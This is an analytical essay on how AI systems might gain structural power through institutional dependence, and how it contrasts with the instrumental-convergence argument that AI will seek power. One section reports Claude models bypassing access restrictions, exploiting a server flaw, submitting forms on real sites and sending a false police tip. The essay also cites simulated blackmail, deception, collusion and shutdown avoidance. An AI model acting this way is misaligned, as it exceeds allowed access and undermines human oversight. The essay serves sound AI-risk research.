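# How AI systems could accumulate structural power without any drive to seek it

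## What is structural power, and can something hold it without wanting it?

Structural power is the capacity to shape what others can do because they rely on your position, whether or not you use that capacity on purpose. The operator of the only deep-water port on a coast has this power over inland exporters, even in years when it asks nothing unusual of them. Sociologists and political scientists developed the idea to study states, firms and markets. In research on risks from artificial intelligence (AI), the better-known concern is that a system with its own goals would seek power because power helps it reach them. But people and institutions could also come to rely on AI systems so heavily that the systems hold structural power without seeking it.

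Most of the AI systems discussed here are built around a language model, a program that produces text. Developers train the model on very large amounts of writing, which sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces from a given input. An AI agent is a model that is connected to tools, such as a mailbox or a database, and allowed to carry out tasks with them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) identifies agents' ability to act directly on whatever they are connected to as the important difference from earlier generative AI.

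Such a system at work usually involves two organisations, which Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act calls the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it under its own authority for non-private purposes. Commonly the provider also runs the model on computers it controls. The deployer then sends its questions to the provider, which can alter the model, raise the price or end the service. Open-weight models give the provider less control, because the developer publishes the weights and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model. Bengio and colleagues report estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability.

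### Winning a contest and being needed

Much of the older research on power started from contests in which two parties want different things, and counted the one that prevailed as powerful. In Hayward and Lukes's dialogue *Nobody to Shoot?* (2012), the sociologist Steven Lukes treats prevailing over opposition as only the first of three dimensions of power, the others being control of the agenda and influence over what people come to believe and desire. Observing who wins a contest reveals much less about a relation in which one side accommodates the other without being asked.

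The American sociologist Richard Emerson started instead from what the weaker party needs. Power, Emerson (1962) argued in *Power-Dependence Relations*, is a property of a relation and not of a person, so that calling someone powerful means little until one adds over whom. The central rule is short:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

In Emerson's account, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B depends on A more when B strongly wants what A can help B get, and less when B can get it elsewhere. Someone who wants to build a house depends more on a lender if they want the house badly and few other lenders will advance the money. An alternative reduces dependence less if it is harder to take up, so a job offer in the next street weakens an employer's hold more than one in a distant city. Emerson left it to evidence to settle exactly how the two variables combine, so we can use the rule to compare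 the dependence in two relations but not to put a figure on either.

Power in this sense is a potential. Emerson measured A's power over B by how much resistance from B A could overcome, and pointed out that it becomes visible only when A demands something B would rather not give. The lender who never makes such a demand still has power. The lender also needs borrowers, so each side has some power over the other, and A's advantage is the difference between the two. Equal powers do not cancel out. Two partners who badly need each other can each exert deep control over the other, and Emerson thought it might even make sense to describe both as controlled by the relation itself.

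Emerson's actors are people and groups, so the rule applies directly to a provider and a deployer, and only by extension to software. But the right-hand side of the equation doesn't include what A wants. B's need and shortage of alternatives are facts about B's situation, and they would be the same if A were indifferent or a machine.

### Setting the framework

Emerson's rule describes power within one pair at a time, but Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, was interested in something wider. In a passage that Gwynn reproduces in *Trade as a Secondary Structure*, Strange defines structural power as the power "to decide how things shall be done", by shaping the frameworks within which states deal with each other, with people and with companies. It has four sources: control over security, over production, over credit, and over knowledge, beliefs and ideas. Whoever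 holds it changes the range of choices open to others without pressing them to make any particular one. For example, a bank that decides which kinds of business can get a loan affects which businesses people are able to start, without telling anyone which one to start.

Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, applies the idea to AI, locating structural power in control over finance, computing infrastructure, supply chains and standards, as well as in ownership of models and data. Drawing on studies of infrastructure, Herrera also argues that a technology has stopped being one tool among others when people have organised their practices around it, need access to it to take part, and cannot replace it without serious disruption. The argument is conceptual, and Herrera does not test it on data, but an observer could look for these conditions.

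Strange's definition still sounds like a description of somebody deciding. In *Structural power*, Guzzini (1993) found that scholars had used the phrase to mean different things: changing the rules on purpose so as to win later, producing effects that nobody intended, and occupying a favoured place in arrangements that no particular actor created. Guzzini reads Strange as having extended power to unintended effects, and borrows Pierre Hassner's image of grass that suffers equally whether the elephants on top of it are fighting or making love. Guzzini's example is the European currency crisis of September 1992. After German reunification pushed up prices, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, raised interest rates, which helped set off a speculative attack on the British pound and the Italian lira. A decision that looked purely domestic had changed the options of other governments.

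The Bundesbank did want something, though not a run on the pound. An older argument by the political scientist Charles Lindblom comes closer to describing power without purpose. As Farrelly (2007) summarises it in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, many economic reforms bring on their own punishment. A government that doubled the minimum wage overnight would face unemployment and an outflow of capital. Employers and investors would be protecting their own finances, without needing to think about the legislature. Politicians foresee this result and don't pursue the reform.

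### Where influence stops and power starts

Power requires some condition beyond dependence, one that distinguishes it from the ordinary effect of one thing on another. Farmers need rain more than they need any bank and have fewer substitutes for it, but that does not give the weather power in this sense.

Clarissa Hayward, in Hayward and Lukes, locates power in constraints that are social in origin and can be remedied. Her example is the American city after the Second World War. Middle-class white families and firms moved to the suburbs, most of them for their own reasons, and the city lost their taxes. The people who stayed, many of them poor and Black, had worse housing and schools as a result. No one coordinated this, but public money had gone into the new suburbs, and the law let each municipality spend its taxes only on its own residents. People could have arranged this differently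 and still can. Lukes would reserve the word "power" for agents who could have acted otherwise, though he accepts that agents can have power whose effects they do not intend. A drought is not power by either standard, because it is neither social in origin nor an agent.

Some rational-choice theorists would not go even this far. They argue that a group that gets what it wants without acting is lucky rather than powerful. Brian Barry defined luck as the chance of getting what you want without trying, and Keith Dowding added that luck can be systematic, attached to certain positions in society. On this view, the owners of capital are lucky to live where no government can risk frightening them. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, reply that owners limit what politicians can do just by carrying on their normal business. They argue that, unlike a lottery win, a decades-long match between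 public decisions and one group's interests has political causes. They point to the Scandinavian countries, where different institutions left capitalists with less of this advantage.

Part of this dispute is about the word "luck", since Dowding never claimed that systematic luck was mere chance. The rest concerns Dowding's practical test, which is to challenge the group's interests and see whether it can respond. An AI provider whose customers cannot easily leave would pass, because it can raise its price or threaten to withdraw. The objection does not apply to an AI system that wants nothing, because luck of this kind means getting what one wants.

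These arguments yield a working test. A system has structural power to the degree that it meets three conditions:

1. **Others' options depend on it.** What people or organisations can do, and on what terms, varies with whether the system works and how it works.
2. **Its outputs settle matters on which people's interests differ.** One person gains by one answer and somebody else by another, and people could have arranged for the matter to come out differently.
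3. **Refusing it is costly.** Those who would rather do without it must give up money, time or something else they need.

Rain meets the first and third conditions. It fails the second because a farmer and a hotel owner may want different weather, but nobody can direct the rain to favour one over the other. An electricity grid also fails the second for most of the year, because neighbours receive the same current, but it begins to meet it when engineers must decide which district to black out. A film-recommendation service may steer what millions of people watch, but anyone can ignore it without losing anything.

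None of the conditions requires a goal, so a critic could fairly complain that they answer the question by definition. But whether power requires intention depends on why we want to identify it. Lukes, following the philosopher Peter Morriss, separates several reasons for wanting a concept of power, including finding out what others can do, deciding whom to hold responsible, and judging how free a society leaves its members. Blame requires somebody who could have acted otherwise, but people can ask what may happen to them without identifying such a person. For this purpose, Guzzini reports, Morriss counted even abilities whose owners are unaware of them. So something can have structural power without wanting it, in the sense that matters to the people who depend on it. Whether the holder is the software, the company behind it, or nobody is a separate question.

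### A benefits agency, on the first day and five years later

In a hypothetical case, a public agency employs 200 caseworkers, who each decide 500 benefits claims a year, or 100,000 in total. The agency buys one AI system from one provider. The system reads each claim and drafts a decision, which a caseworker then approves, changes or discards.

On the first morning, the agency's options hardly depend on the system. If the service failed at noon, the caseworkers would open the files and decide as they had the week before. The drafts do concern matters on which people's interests differ. Suppose the rules tell staff to assess a claimant's earnings over "a representative period", and some caseworkers have always used the last three months while others have used the last year. The system's drafts use the year. That gives less to someone whose hours fell sharply in the spring and more to someone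 who has just found better-paid work. But a caseworker who prefers three months changes the draft, so caseworkers still settle the question. If the agency dropped the system, it would lose a licence fee and suffer some embarrassment. In Emerson's terms, the provider has little power over the agency, because the agency's 200 caseworkers can still do the work without the system.

Now suppose five years pass and the agency doesn't replace most of the caseworkers who leave, so only eighty remain. They still approve every decision, but the agency has planned its deadlines, forms and budget on the assumption that drafts will arrive. Claims stop moving when the service is down, so the first condition holds.

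The second has changed more quietly. Caseworkers each have 1,250 claims to approve in a year, so they seldom revisit the question of earnings. Habit may also play a part. *AI Safety Report 2026* (heise online) describes early findings that reliance on AI tools weakens critical thinking and encourages automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output despite signs that it is wrong. The staff handbook now gives twelve months as the correct reading. Emerson called this kind of adjustment "cost reduction", in which the dependent party changes its values until compliance no longer hurts but remains just as dependent. *Susan Strange meets the everyday* (Arabi, 2025) argues that everyday agents continually shape structural power, and here a few dozen people have helped to make a rule by clicking "approve". Nobody at the provider or the agency chose twelve months over three, and the system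 had no preference.

If the agency refused to keep using the system and switched it off, its 80 caseworkers could decide 40,000 claims a year at the old rate of 500 each. That figure is generous, because some of them joined after the system arrived and have never decided a claim from scratch. At least 60,000 people a year would wait for their money until the agency had hired and trained more caseworkers or installed another system.

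## How does the argument that AI will seek power work?

The better-known argument about AI and power is about systems that pursue goals, unlike the one in the benefits agency, which came to hold structural power without pursuing anything. Almost any goal is easier to reach with money, information and freedom from interference. A capable system with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to acquire these things, even if nobody had designed it to want them.

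### From Omohundro to Carlsmith

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early case in 2008 that AI will seek power. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai et al., 2026) summarises his argument that an advanced system would tend to improve itself, protect itself, keep its goals intact, acquire resources and behave in an economically rational way. These tendencies would appear whatever the system's final goal, unless its designers counteracted them. A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to protect itself, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is destroyed. A system that aims to make paperclips has a reason to stop anyone rewriting its goal, because it can expect fewer paperclips if they do.

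In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this reasoning into a general thesis, instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else. Bostrom argued that certain instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds roughly that making a system more intelligent does not guarantee that it has any particular final goal, such as human welfare. As Tarsney notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), neither Omohundro nor Bostrom made much explicit use of the concept of power. Later writers used it to cover these instrumental goals, because survival, resources and information all increase what an agent can do.

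Joe Carlsmith, writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2021, set out the full argument as a chain of premises. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates it as six claims about the world by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are both powerful and able to act as agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems of this kind will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
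4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

Carlsmith gives each of the six premises a probability conditional on the ones before it, then multiplies them to get the probability of the conclusion. A reader who gave each premise an 80% chance would give the conclusion about a 26% chance.

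The first two premises need little defence, because companies already sell AI agents, and an agent that can carry out a long plan can replace paid labour. The third is more contentious. A system is aligned, roughly, if it pursues what people want it to pursue, and training can fail to produce such a system in more than one way. For example, developers may reward the wrong thing. Thorstad describes a system that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of the red brick's top, so it learned to stand the red brick on its end.

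Even when developers reward the right thing, the system may still learn the wrong goal. Pierucci and colleagues describe a game-playing agent that trained on levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent skilfully avoided the obstacles, ran past the coin and stopped at the end of the level. Such errors are easy to see in a game, but they would be harder to find in a system that wanted power over people, because it would have a reason to hide them.

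The argument uses instrumental convergence in its fourth premise. Carlsmith writes, in a passage Tarsney quotes, that "power is extremely useful to accomplishing objectives", almost by definition. A misaligned system would therefore generally have an incentive to gain and keep power, other things being equal. Critics had long replied that this projects human ambition onto machines, which led a group of researchers to ask whether the tendency would appear in mathematics that assumed nothing about human psychology.

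### Putting a number on a position

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models an agent as moving between a finite number of states. A reward function, R, gives each state a reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much as it can. A discount rate, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much value a reward loses for each step the agent waits. V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from state s.

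That total depends on the reward function. To measure power in general, Turner and colleagues average over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in state s and cannot control that part of the reward. The fraction in front turns a total over all future steps into an amount per step, which keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. POWER is therefore the average best value an agent could get from a position, across many goals it might have.

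Suppose an agent can reach only one outcome from position A but can choose any of three from position B. Every outcome is permanent, and every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. If A's outcome has reward r, the agent collects γr + γ²r + γ³r and so on, which adds up to γr/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves r, which averages 1/2. From B, the same calculation leaves the largest of three random numbers. Three random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into four parts that are equal on average, so the largest averages 3/4. The POWER of A is therefore 1/2 and the POWER of B is 3/4, whatever the discount rate.

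Suppose the agent must choose between A and B and cares only about its long-run average reward. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. In 18 of these, the best reward lies behind B, because B leads to three of the four outcomes. Going to B is therefore the right choice for three quarters of these reward functions, although none of them is defined in terms of power or options.

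Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Roughly, if the long-run possibilities on one side of a fork include a copy of those on the other, then for any reward function, at least as many ways of reassigning its rewards among states favour the larger side as the smaller. Such models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, like the outcome behind A, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. In Pac-Man, where ghosts can kill the player, an agent would tend to stay alive even under reward functions unrelated to the game's normal score.

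### Being put in a strong position

The formula for POWER doesn't depend on how the agent reached its position. If an engineer moved the agent from A to B, its score would rise from 1/2 to 3/4 without the agent having done anything. The benefits agency did something similar when it let its staff shrink. Once the remaining caseworkers seldom questioned a draft, whatever controlled the drafts could bring about many more outcomes.

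But POWER measures what an ideal player could do with a position, which may be far more than its occupant can do. Turner and colleagues point out that some choice of lottery ticket would make you win, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. They therefore define a variant that replaces the best possible behaviour with the behaviour the agent would actually produce for each reward function. A system that behaves the same way under every reward function gets the average reward of 1/2 at both A and B, because it never uses the extra options to pick something better.

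If the agency's drafting system is like this, its POWER in the variant sense has not grown. But the claimants still depend on its drafts, and a provider that can change the model could use the position in ways the model cannot. POWER measures what the occupant of a position could achieve for itself, while structural power measures how far other people's options depend on that position.

### What the theorem leaves open

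The mathematics covers agents that behave optimally in a finite world they can observe completely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that trained systems are rarely optimal, but they expect the main conclusions to generalise. A later chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned behaviour.

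An optimal agent does not always choose the position with more POWER. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one path keeps three outcomes open and has a POWER of 3/4, while the other keeps open two of the same three and has a POWER of 2/3. Yet the first path is the better choice for only a third of reward functions. For the rest, the second path leads more directly to the best outcome.

"Most" here means most ways of rearranging the rewards, with each arrangement counted equally. Developers do not choose reward functions by shuffling numbers, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. They also leave open when an agent that gains POWER would take power away from others. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings. Each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. This changes once the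 friends want different toppings and stop giving way.

### Does useful mean pursued?

Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that this is enough to support the argument. As Thorstad reads it, Bostrom's formulation conflates the claim that certain things would help agents reach a wide range of goals with the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many projects, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Carlsmith's argument needs a third, much stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

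A slight misalignment is not enough to support the argument that AI will seek power. A system that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but has no reason to overthrow anybody. Thorstad argues that to have such a reason, a system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighed everything people would lose. The known training failures mostly involve simple systems, and Thorstad doubts they show that such large errors are likely in systems trained on a vast range of human writing. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused and cited the unnecessary harm.

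That reply is weak evidence of how a model will act, because a model can give a good answer in conversation and still behave differently when it has tools and a task to finish. Pierucci and colleagues cite simulations in which leading models chose blackmail and deception while acknowledging that they were violating a policy.

Thorstad's objections to Turner and colleagues' theorem are more persuasive. One is that a tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why people could not stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it was trying. Another uses a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Designers could then get rid of dangerous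 agents by telling them about Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat counting sheep as much the same as being off, the number of states each option leads to is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

Dreamland weakens the counting argument more than it weakens Omohundro's informal argument, which relies on the claim that an agent must be around to pursue its particular goal. An agent that wants to make paperclips in the real world has no use for Dreamland, which contains no paperclips, but it has no use for shutdown either. Omohundro's reasoning therefore still holds, provided that the agent has such a goal and little else to weigh against it.

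Thorstad also questions what rearranged rewards can show about an actual agent. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her could in theory have had those two values swapped. That does not mean this person nearly became a robber, because people do not acquire values at random through upbringing and moral learning. AI systems may not acquire goals at random through training either. If training usually produces goals close to the intended ones, the number of dangerous goals it could have produced hardly matters, so the dispute returns to Carlsmith's third premise.

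Tarsney gives a qualified defence of the original idea without Turner and colleagues' assumptions about rewards. Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. The argument assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes, and that its goals are random, meaning no outcome is favoured in advance. Tarsney proves that if one position offers every lottery another does and some extra ones, such an agent is more likely to choose it. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, as a large sum of money might, the agent is almost certain to choose the position with more power and will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

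Real choices seldom look like this, because gaining one option usually means giving up another. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others at one in six each. An agent that likes three of the outcomes equally and hates the fourth prefers the first position, where it is sure to avoid the bad outcome. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where it gets that outcome half the time instead of a third of the time. So neither position is simply more powerful. Tarsney proves that if we know nothing about agents' goals, no ranking of all positions by power can predict their choices.

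The prediction that an agent will seek power is much stronger when the agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find that attractive unless they were already doing very well or would have to give up a lot to try. In a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and rules out other options, instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what an agent will do.

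Tarsney and Thorstad therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Tarsney thinks the usefulness of power is enough to infer that an agent will pursue it, if the agent's goals are unknown and it has enough to gain. But Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. Thorstad thinks the inference fails without evidence about the goals that training produces. That evidence has to come from observing AI systems at work, because the proofs cannot provide it.

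### Getting round a restriction

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) lists four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies, though Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

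In one case involving a homicide, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, according to the IANS news agency report *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The model left the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

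Whether this was power-seeking depends on what Claude gained and why. Power-seeking means acting to gain resources, influence or freedom from control because these help to reach a goal. The false tip gave Claude none of these. Getting past a limit on a web tool fits the definition better, since it freed the model from a control that stood in the way of a task. But Carlsmith's argument concerns agents that value a stronger position for what it would let them do later, not agents that break a rule only to finish the task at hand. Running commands on a server comes closest to what he describes, because control of a server is useful for many purposes. Still, none of Anthropic's four categories consists of keeping access for later or resisting correction.

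Anthropic had made a similar distinction in September, when it assessed earlier and more serious cybersecurity incidents. It found that the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given throughout, and that they did not conceal evidence or try to coordinate with other agents. In some cases they tried to stop the task. However, when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely. Anthropic uses a separate term, agentic misalignment, for cases in which a model pursues its own motivation against the user's instructions, such as protecting another model.

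Working around a restriction to finish a task is thus at most a narrow and short-lived kind of power-seeking. It supports one part of the argument, that capable agents may treat limits set by people as obstacles, and it is a reason not to rely on the good sense that models show in conversation. It is much weaker evidence that models will pursue lasting power. Pierucci and colleagues, who take instrumental convergence as established, cite a review that found no clear example of full, intentional power-seeking in AI systems. They suggest that the systems were probably not yet sophisticated enough. That may be right, but we would also expect no clear examples if the theory were wrong.

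### Two routes compared

AI systems could gain power through people's dependence on them even if every doubt about the power-seeking argument proved correct. Under the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, people could lose influence over whole economies and states this way, through a series of individually useful deployments. Dependence could also help a system that did seek power, because more power would be within its reach where people already relied on it.

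AI systems that seek power and AI systems that accumulate it without seeking it call for different precautions, although aligning each system individually may not be enough in either case. Pierucci and colleagues describe market simulations in which AI agents divided up commodities or reduced competition without being told to collude, while each pursued its assigned goal.

| | Power-seeking | Power through dependence |
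|---|---|---|
| **What drives it** | The system's own goals, which power would help it reach | People and institutions reorganising their work around the system |
| **What it needs from the AI** | Goals, the ability to plan, and a realistic chance of success | Usefulness, in a setting with few good alternatives |
| **Warning signs** | Concealing actions, resisting shutdown, keeping access that a task does not require | Outages that halt the work, staff who cannot do it unaided, budgets that assume the system will stay |
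| **Is aligning each system enough?** | Largely, if the alignment holds, though agents may still collude | No, because a well-behaved system can be just as hard to do without |
| **Remedy** | Better alignment, monitoring, and limits on what a system can reach | Working alternatives, and people who can still do the job |

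## What is infrastructural power, and does the idea fit AI?

States have long gained power from people's dependence on them. In *The autonomous power of the state*, the British sociologist Mann (1984) asked how governments gained power over the societies that had set them up, and attributed much of it to how useful governments were. He was writing about states from ancient Mesopotamia to the Soviet Union, so applying his ideas to AI takes some argument.

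### Two kinds of state power

Mann distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that a state's ruling elite can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with civil society (the classes, churches, companies and other groups outside the state). Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to penetrate civil society and carry out political decisions throughout its territory. Mann illustrates the difference with the Red Queen, who can have anyone near her beheaded on a whim, while people out of her sight are much safer.

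In modern democracies it is the other way round. The government can tax income at source, which no state could do before about 1850, and it supports much of the population through wages, pensions and family allowances. But its leaders do not openly kill their opponents or seize their property. Since a state can have much or little of either power, Mann derives four types:

| | Little infrastructural power | Much infrastructural power |
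|---|---|---|
| **Little despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European states, which governed through nobles, clergy and towns | Bureaucratic: the capitalist democracies |
| **Much despotic power** | Imperial: the Akkadian, Egyptian, Assyrian, Persian and Roman states | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union |

Real states only approximate these types. Mann thought the Nazi and Soviet governments had probably given up some infrastructural power to gain despotic power, since neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did. Infrastructural power has grown over the long run, greatly helped by industry, while despotic power has risen and fallen with no overall trend.

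### How states extended their reach

Mann lists four techniques that helped states reach further into society:

1. A central division of labour. An army that coordinates separate infantry, cavalry and artillery will normally defeat one that mixes them up.
2. Literacy. Officials can send messages that stay the same across the whole territory, and can write down and store people's legal responsibilities.
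3. Coinage, weights and measures. People can exchange goods in units whose value the state ultimately guarantees.
4. Fast communication and transport. Better roads, ships and telegraphs carry orders, people and supplies.

The last of these long set a hard limit on how far rulers could govern directly. Mann estimates that before Alexander the Great, an army in the Near East could march at most 60 to 75 miles without support. Even the despots who claimed the most power therefore had to govern distant provinces through local notables.

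None of the techniques is exclusive to the state. In Mesopotamia, scribes at state storehouses developed writing to record possessions and debts, and for a long time only the bureaucracy used it. By about 1000 BC, simpler alphabets had spread to peasant traders, village priests and trading peoples such as the Phoenicians and Greeks, whose power came to rival that of the empires. Techniques have also moved to the state. The Soviet state's accounting and surveillance systems resembled those that Western companies had pioneered.

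### From usefulness to independence

Mann tries to explain why the state ends up with power of its own when anyone can use the same techniques. He starts with the fact that complex societies need some rules that bind everybody, so the people who supply those rules become hard to do without. States also do many jobs for many groups, and can play those groups off against each other. But Mann notes that a ruthless committee chair can do that too, so he looks for something that only states have.

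Mann traces the state's autonomy to territorial centralisation. A state's authority extends from a centre across its territory and stops at the border. Companies and churches are not organised this way. General Motors, in his example, rules the assembly of cars and some of the economic prospects of its employees, shareholders and customers, but not the land around Detroit. Such groups can monitor a state they have supported, but they could not do its job without reorganising themselves.

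Mann sums up the growth of despotism as "First function, then exploitation". Groups in society freely give resources to the state because central control is useful to them, for instance in war, and later cannot fully recover what they gave. Exploitation does not always follow. In western Europe, the state's growing reach also strengthened property owners, and attempts at absolute rule failed.

The benefits agency in the earlier example went through something like the first stage when it adopted the drafts because they were useful and then came to rely on them.

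### Reach without goals

Mann hesitated to call the democracies "bureaucratic" because of the word's negative connotations, but he kept it because a bureaucracy has great organisational capacity "yet cannot set its own goals". Voters, financiers and other outside groups largely control what the state does, and the state enforces their decisions through its infrastructure. An institution can therefore have great reach without goals of its own, and so could an AI system.

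But in Mann's bureaucratic state, someone outside the bureaucracy has made a decision. Nobody chose the benefits agency's twelve-month rule, yet it applied to every claimant. Mann's definition is about carrying out political decisions, so it covers this case only if we stretch it to include decisions that nobody deliberately made.

Mann also argues that a state with more infrastructural power makes more binding rules and is more likely to have despotic power over individuals, and perhaps over marginal minorities. Democracies are weak against dominant groups but strong against individuals. Mann mentions officials who decide in secret that somebody is not eligible for a benefit. The claimant just gets a letter, without the chance an industry has to negotiate with a ministry over a new rule.

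Mann says this is likely but does not test it. In his history, states' reach grew for thousands of years without a matching growth in despotism. This does not necessarily count against his claim, because the history is about elites' power over society's major groups. A state can lose power over those groups while gaining it over people who take no part in the negotiations.

AI could add to this effect by making rules cheaper to apply. Suppose the benefits agency wanted to decide each of its 100,000 claims again every month. That would mean 1.2 million decisions a year. If each caseworker could make 500 a year, the agency would need 2,400 caseworkers, so without AI it would drop the idea. With AI, drafting the decisions would cost little, and the agency would be tempted to let them take effect unread. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar uses the title phrase for automated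 systems that people use to exercise power over others by largely determining what those others may know, what they may have and what their options will be.

### Later revisions

In *Infrastructural Power Revisited*, Mann (2008) returned to the relation between despotic and infrastructural power. According to Orovitz Sanmartino (2026), in *Poder infraestructural y gubernamentalidad algorítmica en la era del capitalismo digital*, Mann stressed there that despotic power tends to recede in liberal democracies as infrastructural power expands, though it does not disappear. He also linked the state's deeper penetration of society to growing, though contested, demands for political representation. This is more a change of emphasis than a reversal of his 1984 essay, which treated the two powers as independent dimensions and warned that the state's reach could encourage despotism over the weak. The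 later account gives more weight to what society gains as the state reaches further.

The concept itself turned out to be less precise than its popularity suggested. Soifer (2008), in *State Infrastructural Power*, found three readings of it in Mann's definitions: what the central state is capable of, how far its institutions reach across the territory, and what effects it has on society. Assuming for the moment that each could be expressed as a number, Soifer combined them like this:

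infrastructural power = capabilities × reach × effects

Because the three are multiplied, a state that completely lacks any one of them has no infrastructural power. The same check is useful for AI. A highly capable model that no institution uses has no reach. A chatbot that millions of people use to pass the time has reach, but its effects may be slight.

Stathis Kalyvas's work on civil war examines how both governments and insurgents control a population. Soifer also points out that this work raises the possibility that non-state actors have infrastructural power. If an insurgent army can have it, a company could too, in principle.

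### The four techniques in an AI system

Literacy has the closest counterpart in AI. Writing let a ruler send the same words to every province, but officials could still interpret them differently. A language model can interpret them in much the same way in every office, as it did at the benefits agency.

The division of labour also has a clear counterpart in AI. One AI agent can split up a job, give the parts to other agents and assemble the results. But the deployer usually chooses the job, so this technique mainly extends the deployer's reach.

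Coinage, weights and measures have a looser counterpart in AI. AI systems produce scores and categories that let an organisation compare unlike things, such as two job applicants. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) draws on the sociology of infrastructure to argue that benchmarks are not neutral, because they help determine whose knowledge about AI counts. But nobody guarantees the value of a score as a state guarantees its coins, so its value depends on whether other organisations accept it.

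An AI provider can communicate far faster than any ancient empire could. When it changes a model that runs on its own computers, the change can reach deployers on every continent the same day. However, a deployer's own copy of an open-weight model stays the same until the deployer alters it. A drafting system also moves only information, so a bank still has to pay the pension and a bailiff still has to seize the car.

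The techniques therefore transfer fairly well. For Mann, however, they could not explain the state's independence, precisely because everyone can use them.

### Territory, law and staff

An AI provider looks more like General Motors than like a state, because it supplies a specialised function wherever customers want it and governs no territory. However, in 2021 Steve Sisolak, then governor of Nevada, proposed that technology companies establish their own governments (Atal, 2025).

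Scholars have questioned whether even state power stops at the border. Stokols and Kollar (2024), in *Extended state infrastructure power in an age of networked competition*, compare Thailand and Taiwan and describe state authority that works through networks. In Thailand, the company CP Group used its connections to China to act as a go-between for the two countries, which helped it win state infrastructure contracts. *Infrastructural Power and the State in the Age of Geoeconomic Competition* (2026), in the *European Journal of Social Theory*, holds that Mann's concept, though influential, "requires reevaluation". *Infrastructural Ordering* (2026) applies similar thinking to private operators. It argues that certain digital infrastructures are a form of global ordering because others must rely on them to act, and that their operators are therefore actors in global governance.

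If territory matters less for AI, centralisation could still provide some of the power that Mann attributed to the two together. He argued that scattered groups could not do for themselves what the centre did. Most organisations that use AI could not build a leading model either. As Herrera argues, the concentration of infrastructure limits who can take part in frontier development and leaves others as adopters, clients or rule-takers. But a state has no rival within its borders, so people have to emigrate to leave its control. AI providers compete, and a deployer that dislikes one can switch to another, even if switching is expensive.

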